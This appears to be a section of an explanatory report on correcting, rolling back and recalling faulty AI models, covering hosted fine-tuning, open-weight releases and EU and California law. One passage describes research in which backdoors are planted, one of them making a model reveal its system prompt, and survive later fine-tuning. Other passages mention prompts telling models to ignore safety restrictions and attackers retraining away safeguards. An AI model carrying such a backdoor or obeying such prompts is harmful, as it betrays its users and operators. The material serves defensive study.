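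Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, gives customers more time. It stops fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 when the base model retires but keeps existing fine-tuned models running for another year.

| Seller | New fine-tuning on the old base | Existing fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | Ends 6 January 2027 | Stop with the base on 14 January 2027 |
| Google Cloud, Gemini | Closed to new users a month before the base retires | Apparently stop with the base |
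| AWS | Ends when the base becomes Legacy | Continue through the Legacy period |
| Microsoft, GPT-4.1 | Ends when the base retires | Continue for a year after that |

Two customers who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same data could have very different amounts of time to replace their models, depending on which provider they used. A customer who downloads an open-weight model can keep the old base model indefinitely.

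### Faults that survive fine-tuning

Customers might hope that their own training has removed a fault in the base model. The best evidence comes from security experiments in which researchers plant a bad behaviour in a model, train the model further and check whether the behaviour remains. Such a behaviour, called a backdoor, appears only under a condition that the attacker has chosen.

In one experiment in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers used a set of programming examples to plant a backdoor that made a model reveal its system prompt. They then fine-tuned the model for the unrelated task of sorting news articles by subject. When the attacker's condition was met, the model still revealed the prompt about 40 per cent of the time.

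The fine-tuned model sorted 91.55 per cent of news articles correctly, against 91.68 per cent for one built on a clean base, so a customer who tested only its accuracy would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

Several teams have studied fine-tuning on clean examples as a way to remove backdoors with little compute, but *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that some backdoors survive later training. How much survives probably depends on how the attacker planted the behaviour and how closely the later training resembles it.

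*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) uses a test that customers could adapt. The researchers plant a behaviour in a model, then train the model on clean examples of the same task, as a company might do to remove the behaviour. Next, they train it on programming and maths, as a customer might do for its own purposes. By checking for a known fault after each round, customers could see whether the repair worked and whether the fault came back after further training.

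Backdoors are a poor guide to accidental faults, though, because an attacker wants the behaviour to stay hidden and last. An ordinary fault such as excessive agreeableness appears in everyday answers, so a customer's training examples are more likely to correct it, but perhaps only in the situations they cover. If a shop fine-tuned a flattering model on 500 blunt answers about refunds, the model might become blunt about refunds but still praise a bad business plan. There seem to be no public measurements of how often accidental faults survive fine-tuning, so a customer should assume that its model has the base model's fault until a test shows otherwise.

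### Moving the changes to another base

The untested 2.2 in the example is the corrected base plus the customer's change (1.7 + 0.5). Applying the provider's correction to the fine-tuned model gives the same number (2.5 − 0.3). Moving the customer's change to the corrected base is therefore the same repair as applying the base's correction to the customer's model, and one experiment can test both.

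In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) transferred fine-tuning between two versions of Meta's Llama, each with about 8 billion weights. Meta had fine-tuned both versions to follow instructions. For each version, the researchers subtracted the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights, then added the difference to the other version's base model, without further training.

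Moving the changes from Llama 3.1 back to 3.0 is the closer match to a rollback. The scores are percentages:

| Test | Fine-tuned 3.1 | 3.0 base with 3.1's changes | 3.0 base alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 86.5 | 82.8 | 55.6 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 50.3 | 44.7 | 17.3 |
| Science reasoning (ARC) | 83.8 | 83.0 | 79.7 |
| Difficult science (GPQA) | 31.3 | 25.9 | 22.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.9 | 70.0 | 66.7 |
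| Following instructions (IFEval) | 80.5 | 76.6 | 34.5 |

The combination worked surprisingly well given that nobody had trained it, but it scored 0.8 to 5.6 points lower than the fine-tuned 3.1 on all six tests. Lin and colleagues compare it with Meta's own fine-tuned 3.0, which it matched or beat on five of the six. That comparison makes sense for a model developer, but a customer rolling back would care more about the comparison with the fine-tuned 3.1 they had been using.

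In another experiment, closer to what a customer does, the team fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct separately on about 15,000 examples in each of Malagasy and Sinhala and 17,000 in Turkish, then applied each set of changes to 3.1. On a test of general knowledge in Turkish, the changes raised 3.1's score from 27.7 to 43.2 per cent, the same score they had produced on 3.0. The Malagasy score rose from 27.6 to 32.3 per cent. The Sinhala score fell from 33.0 to 32.3 per cent because 3.1 alone was already better at Sinhala than the fine-tuned 3.0 model.

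The method can fail badly when the two bases are further apart, but it worked between adjacent copies in one test. Lin and colleagues took five copies of another model, OLMo 2, from successive points in its training and fine-tuned each on 220,000 maths examples. Adding the fifth copy's fine-tuning changes to the untuned fourth copy raised its score on school maths from 64.5 to 72.9 per cent, not far below the 75.7 per cent it reached with its own fine-tuning.

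Applying the same changes to the third copy, one further back, did not improve its score, which was 24.0 per cent with the changes and 24.4 without them. The third copy's own fine-tuning raised its score to 60.4 per cent. Between the third and fourth copies, OLMo's developers had started a new stage of training with different data. Changes from the first copy lowered the fifth copy's score from 65.5 to 19.6 per cent.

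Changes from the third copy improved the fourth, but changes from the fourth made the third slightly worse. This is discouraging for rollbacks, which move changes from a newer base to an older one. Lin and colleagues conclude that the method works best when the two bases are "linearly connected", which roughly means that a model with weights anywhere on a straight line between theirs would still work well.

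A provider could therefore use the method to produce a candidate repair within minutes if the faulty base was a small update of the previous one and had the same internal structure. The provider would have to do this itself, since customers of a hosted model don't have the base's weights. If the candidate wasn't good enough, it could still save time as a starting point for retraining. Lin and colleagues found that training from such a combination was faster and gave better results than starting from the new base alone.

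None of these experiments tests whether the method removes a fault. The scores measure what the model can do, and a model can get better at maths while still flattering users just as much. The difference between two base models also includes everything else the provider changed, so a customer may lose an improvement it relied on.

The customer's own changes may also contain the fault. Many companies use a model to help write their training examples. If a company used the flattering base model for this, the examples probably contain some of the flattery, and its adapter has learned it from them. The flattery would remain if the company moved the adapter to a corrected base or retrained it on the same examples, so the company would have to clean up the examples before retraining.

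### Retesting a thousand variants

A customer has to test the new combination whichever repair it chooses. For a change of Gemini version, Google Cloud lists tests of the customer's code, the quality of the answers and, for customers who reserve capacity, how the application handles many requests at once. It also tells customers to repeat every evaluation they did when they first built the application.

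Here is an illustrative estimate, with invented numbers, for a provider whose faulty base has 1,000 fine-tuned variants:

| Task | Calculation | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Run 500 test questions on each variant | 500,000 answers, scored automatically | Almost none |
| Check 20 answers per variant by hand | 1,000 × 20 × 3 minutes | 1,000 hours |
| Retrain and retest the 10 per cent that fail | 100 × 20 hours | 2,000 hours |

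The total is 3,000 hours, mostly from the failures. If 30 per cent of the variants failed instead of 10 per cent, the total would be 7,000 hours. Testing the base model alone needs to be done only once, however many people use it.

The 3,000 hours of work isn't much when spread over 1,000 customers. Nine in ten would need one hour each, and the rest would need 21. This assumes that every customer has a set of test questions and someone who knows the right answers. A small firm that paid a contractor to fine-tune its model two years ago may have neither. The provider can't easily do the work for its customers, because it would take 25 staff three 40-hour weeks, and they wouldn't know which of an insurer's claims a model should flag.

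In the meantime, the provider can keep the faulty base running for customers who haven't finished, which takes up accelerators it may need for the corrected one. Or it can set a deadline and then switch the remaining variants to the plain corrected base, which is safer if the fault is dangerous but may break a customer's product. It could reasonably set deadlines according to the potential harm, such as a day for a variant that advises patients and a month for one that writes product descriptions.

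## Models that customers and the public run themselves

When other people hold a copy of a model's weights, the developer can publish a correction but can't install it, and often doesn't know who needs it. Anyone with a copy can go back to an older version at any time without asking the developer.

### Where the copies go

Some developers license a model to a customer that runs it on its own servers, cut off from the internet. Suppose the customer is a defence ministry. The developer has a contract with the ministry and knows whom to call, so it can offer a corrected file within a day. But the ministry's staff have to carry the file in, scan it for malicious code, test it and load it. If they accept new files only on Thursdays and then test them for a week, a correction that is ready on a Friday reaches users 13 days later. The developer has to ask the ministry to find out whether the correction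 has been installed.

A contract can require the customer to install urgent corrections by a deadline and confirm that it has done so. O'Brien and colleagues also advise developers to take particular care when partners have access to the weights. Their plan does not cover openly released models.

A company can also download an open-weight model without signing anything or telling the developer. If it sells hosted access to the model, it can change the version for all its customers at once. But the developer's correction reaches those customers only if the hosting company notices it and decides to use it.

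The hardest copies to reach are those that users share with one another. Someone compresses a model to fit a gaming PC and uploads it under a new name, then someone else fine-tunes that copy and uploads the result. After a few such steps, the person running the model may not know which original it came from, and so may not realise that a warning about the original applies to it.

A developer can't tell from download counts how many faulty copies are in use. One company may download a model once and copy it to 200 servers, while another may download the same file every night and delete it in the morning.

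### Microsoft's withdrawal of WizardLM-2

In April 2024 researchers at Microsoft Research Asia published WizardLM-2, a language model that anyone could download, and took it down a few hours later. They had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks a model for offensive or harmful output, according to a 16 April apology that Android Authority reproduces. Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must approve every model before publication, according to an employee's account in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*.

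Several people had downloaded the model in those few hours, and they re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could now effectively remove it from the internet. Microsoft declined to comment.

CrowdStrike's program could fetch the corrected file by itself if the computer stayed on long enough. Microsoft had no such way to update downloaded copies of WizardLM-2, which were just files on people's disks.

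Deleting the model also made some people want it more. According to OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, Reddit users clamoured for a model they presumed was toxic, and many people uploaded copies. OctoAI, which ran models for other businesses, had launched WizardLM-2 on its service at almost the same moment Microsoft withdrew it, and kept it there. It listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", after the model Microsoft had made it from. A customer who saw only that name would not have known that Microsoft had withdrawn the model.

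OctoAI had a company called Vijil test WizardLM-2 for toxicity. On 9,900 prompts, WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 and its base model scored 89.46 (higher is better). The largest difference was on prompts meant to draw out insults, which WizardLM-2 passed 96.5 per cent of the time and the base model 75.6 per cent. WizardLM-2 did worse only on a set of 50 adversarial prompts, failing two while the base model failed none.

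OctoAI was offering the model to customers, so it had an interest in a good result. The overall scores are also hard to interpret. A third model scored 92.93 overall but passed at least 95.4 per cent of the prompts in every category, so the total can't be an ordinary average. Still, the results for individual categories suggest that WizardLM-2 was less toxic than the base model, which anyone could already download.

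Microsoft's own test might have had a different result. The researchers said they were completing it quickly, but their Hugging Face account listed no public models in June 2026. People made the copies before anyone knew the result, so the copies would have spread just as fast if the test had found something dangerous.

### Why developers can't take weights back

OpenAI acknowledged the same limit when it released two open-weight models in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could train the models to ignore their safety rules, and that OpenAI would then have no way to add protections or revoke access. The larger model is about 65 GB, small enough to fit on a cheap USB stick, and can run on a single accelerator.

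OpenAI also gave up the legal right to take the models back. It released them under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence that grants perpetual and irrevocable permission to copy and use the work. If OpenAI publishes a corrected version, people may still lawfully use the old one.

OpenAI therefore tried to find out beforehand how dangerous the larger model could become. Its staff trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology, chemistry and computer attacks, as a malicious user might. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even these versions did not reach the company's "High" risk level. The test used the training methods OpenAI had in 2025. If somebody finds a better method in 2027, they can apply it to the same weights, and OpenAI can't respond by replacing those weights.

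The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that a "wholesale rollback" of weights is impossible once people can download them. Deleting them from the main websites still makes copies harder to find, which deters many casual malicious users, but a determined one can get the file from somebody who kept it.

Staff of Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, helped write *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The paper identifies which procedures in an earlier set of safety procedures assume that the developer can still restrict, monitor or roll back a model, and proposes substitutes. It offers no way to reverse the release of a model that turns out to be unacceptably dangerous. It says only that the response has to come from the wider ecosystem, meaning the websites, companies and users that have copies.

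Tse and colleagues also point out that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can't take them back once they are out, so the order of a release matters. Z.AI first let selected security partners test its GLM-5.3 model under controlled conditions, then offered it through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety tests. While the model ran only on servers that Z.AI controlled, the company could have withdrawn it from everyone. But the delay helps only with faults that appear before the weights are published, and some take much longer.

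Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable protections, because nobody can reactivate a skill that the model never learned. This approach doesn't help with ordinary faults such as excessive agreeableness. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tying each release to specific safety tests and withholding any model that can't be released safely.

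### Counting the models that answer strangers

Nobody knows how many people run their own models, but researchers can count some of the models that are reachable from the internet. Many people use Ollama, a free program that downloads and runs open-weight models. Ollama doesn't require a password, but it normally accepts requests only from the computer it is on. A single setting opens it to the internet, and a common installation method does so by default.

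Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet for computers running Ollama every day from 14 February 2025 to 13 February 2026, except for three days. They tried the port number Ollama uses at every address in IPv4, the older and still very common system of internet addresses. When a computer responded, they requested its list of models and its Ollama version, but they did not send the models any prompts.

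One study found 152,137 addresses over a year and 16,059 on the last day. About a quarter of all the addresses appeared on only one day. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a separate study with the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 in 130 countries over 293 days.

Both totals may count the same computer more than once, because an internet provider can give it a new address. The figure for a single day is a better guide to how many computers were reachable at once. It is a poor guide to how many self-hosted models there are, because both studies could find only computers that ran Ollama and were open to the internet, which would exclude a bank running a model behind a firewall, for example.

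Xu and colleagues also checked whether people installed fixes. For five security flaws in Ollama, they listed the addresses running a version without the fix and looked at them again on the last day of the study. Depending on the flaw, only 0.43 to 2.90 per cent had upgraded, and 30 to 65 per cent had disappeared.

Some owners of the missing computers may have upgraded and then closed them to the internet, so these upgrade rates may be too low. But even if the highest upgrade rate and the highest disappearance rate belonged to the same flaw, only about 8 per cent of the addresses still visible would have upgraded (2.9 ÷ 35).

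For one of the flaws, the share of visible installations without the fix fell from 61 to 41 per cent in two months because old installations were disappearing and new ones were arriving with a newer version. A developer who looked only at the overall figures could easily conclude, wrongly, that many people were installing the correction. Turnover can also increase the share of installations with a flaw. The share with the oldest of the five flaws rose slightly over the year because a version from 2024 remained very popular.

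These upgrades are to the program that runs the models, not to the weights. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how often people replace a faulty model. People who leave a computer open to the internet without a password are probably less careful than most about updates, so a company with its own IT department should do better.

Getting a corrected model to these computers could be harder than updating Ollama. SentinelLABS found that 72 per cent of the model formats it observed were compressed to 4 bits per weight, often about a quarter of the original size. If the developer publishes only full-size weights, somebody has to compress the corrected version before most of these users can run it. At least 201 computers had a standard prompt with instructions to ignore the model's safety restrictions, and their owners are unlikely to want a correction that makes the model more cautious.

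Working out whom to warn is also difficult. SentinelLABS could not tell what type of network nearly a fifth of the computers were on, let alone who owned them. Companies that rent out servers have their customers' contact details. Xu and colleagues found that ten of these companies accounted for 47 per cent of observations, counting each address once for every day it appeared. Those ten companies could warn many owners whom a model's developer could never identify.

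### What the holder gains

One big reason people run their own models is that the developer no longer controls them. Suppose a hospital uses version 4 of an open-weight model to summarise patients' notes, and the developer publishes version 5. The hospital tries version 5 on one server for a month and finds that it sometimes leaves out the dose of a drug. The hospital stays on version 4, and no patient is affected.

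If the hospital had already switched, it could go back the same afternoon. It would not have to convince the developer that anything was wrong or wait for it to act, as ChatGPT's users had to when GPT-4o became too flattering. Anyone with their own copy of a model can also revert over a fault that bothers nobody else, whereas a hosted model's provider has to weigh one customer's complaint against everyone else's needs.

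Keeping an old version takes little storage. Two versions of OpenAI's larger open-weight model take up about 130 GB, a small part of a modern disk. A downloaded file also doesn't expire, whereas a provider of hosted models may let customers choose a dated snapshot but eventually retires it.

Nobody can suspend the model remotely either, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 because of a government order. A similar order to the developer of an open-weight model would stop further official downloads but leave the hospital's copy running. To stop that copy, the government would have to know about it, have authority over the hospital, and order the hospital to stop using it. A local model also keeps working when the developer has an outage, goes bankrupt or loses its internet connection.

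People who have a model's weights can also repair it themselves, by fine-tuning it on examples of the right behaviour or putting a filter in front of it, and can publish the result. Outside researchers can examine the weights for the cause of a fault, which they can't do through an API. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that having more people involved makes it more likely, though not certain, that somebody will find a flaw. Tse and colleagues add that security teams can adapt an open-weight model to their own networks and respond faster to an attack, without depending on a few providers.

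Some benefits of self-run models are unrelated to faults. A clinic can keep patients' data on its own premises, a researcher can repeat an old experiment on exactly the same model, and speakers of a language that large companies neglect can train a model to use that language better.

But a holder can roll back easily only if it does the work a provider would otherwise do. It has to notice the fault, keep the old weights and the software that runs them, and have somebody who knows how to switch back. The Ollama figures suggest that many people don't do even basic maintenance. A small firm that installed a model and forgot about it could run a faulty version for years, whereas the provider of a hosted service would have replaced it without the firm noticing.

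Whether users replace a faulty model also depends on who the fault hurts. A hospital whose model leaves out drug doses will probably install a correction once it hears of one. A criminal whose model is unusually good at writing malicious software has no reason to replace it. Local control therefore works best for faults that hurt the user. The ability to revert everyone at once is much more valuable when a fault hurts other people, but the developer gives up that ability by publishing the weights.

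### What European law asks of developers and users

In the EU AI Act's terms, Microsoft's deletion of WizardLM-2 would count as a withdrawal but not a recall, because it did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

A recall under the Act may aim to return the system to its provider. Returning a physical product removes it from use, but a customer who sends back a file may still have the original. Recalling model weights therefore has to mean deleting the copies or no longer running them.

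Article 20 deals with high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, the organisations that use the system. These duties do not apply yet.

The provider in Article 20 and the developer of the model are often different companies. Suppose a recruitment company builds applicant-screening software on an open-weight model and sells it to 300 employers. The recruitment company is the provider of the high-risk system, so it must correct the system. It has a list of its customers and may be able to update their software, whereas the model's developer may not know who they are.

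Article 26 of the Act also requires organisations that use a high-risk system to inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk. This could work where a developer's order can't, because the duty falls on whoever can switch the system off.

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. But even under threat of a fine, a provider of open weights can't remove copies from other people's computers, so it could probably do little more than end official downloads, warn the public and release a corrected version.

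### California's shutdown rule

California's legislature addressed the problem in SB 1047, a bill on very large AI models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Before it started training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly.

The bill limited a full shutdown to training and to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". A company that hosted a model would have needed a way to stop every copy on its own servers. If a company had published the weights, it would still have needed a way to stop the copies it controlled, but not those on other people's PCs.

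This avoided requiring the impossible of developers, and without it the bill might have amounted to a ban on publishing the weights of the largest models. But it also meant that the shutdown duty covered the least for the models that would be hardest to shut down. The bill would have addressed that risk separately by requiring developers to take reasonable care that their models and derivatives did not pose an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling very serious harm.

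### What a recall order could achieve

Suppose an authority orders the developer of a dangerously faulty model to recall it. The likely result depends on where the copies are:

| | Licensed copy on isolated servers | Open-weight model run by a company | Copies passed between strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the developer can tell | The customer, by name | Companies that have made themselves known, and others through a public notice | Whoever reads a public notice |
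| What the developer can do | Require deletion or replacement, if the contract allows it | Publish a correction and ask companies to use it | Delete its own downloads and ask websites to remove copies |
| What the authority can add | An order to the customer | Orders to companies within its jurisdiction | Orders to websites and server companies |
| Copies likely to remain | Forgotten backups | Companies abroad or unknown to the authority | Many, on private disks |

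A recall of the licensed model could be nearly complete. If the developer has 30 customers, it can contact all of them in a day and ask each to certify in writing that it has deleted the faulty version. The developer can't inspect their servers, but a customer that lied would risk a lawsuit and the loss of future corrections. The main difficulty is that a customer that relies on the model, such as a ministry, may refuse to delete it until a tested replacement is running.

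Orders to switch off an open-weight model that companies run would be most useful if they went to the companies that sell access to it. One order to a firm like OctoAI could switch off the model for all the firm's customers at once. A company that uses the model only for its own staff is harder to find, because outsiders can't see that use.

An order could make the model harder to find but could not recover copies that strangers already hold. Websites can search for files identical to the original, but they would miss many altered copies because compressing or fine-tuning a model changes its file. Tse and colleagues describe hidden marks that developers can put into the weights to trace such copies, but note that these are harder to preserve when anyone can alter the model. The AI Act's definition of a recall also covers only systems supplied to "deployers", a term that excludes people who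 use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The recall would therefore not cover a hobbyist who runs the faulty model at home, even if the authority could locate them.
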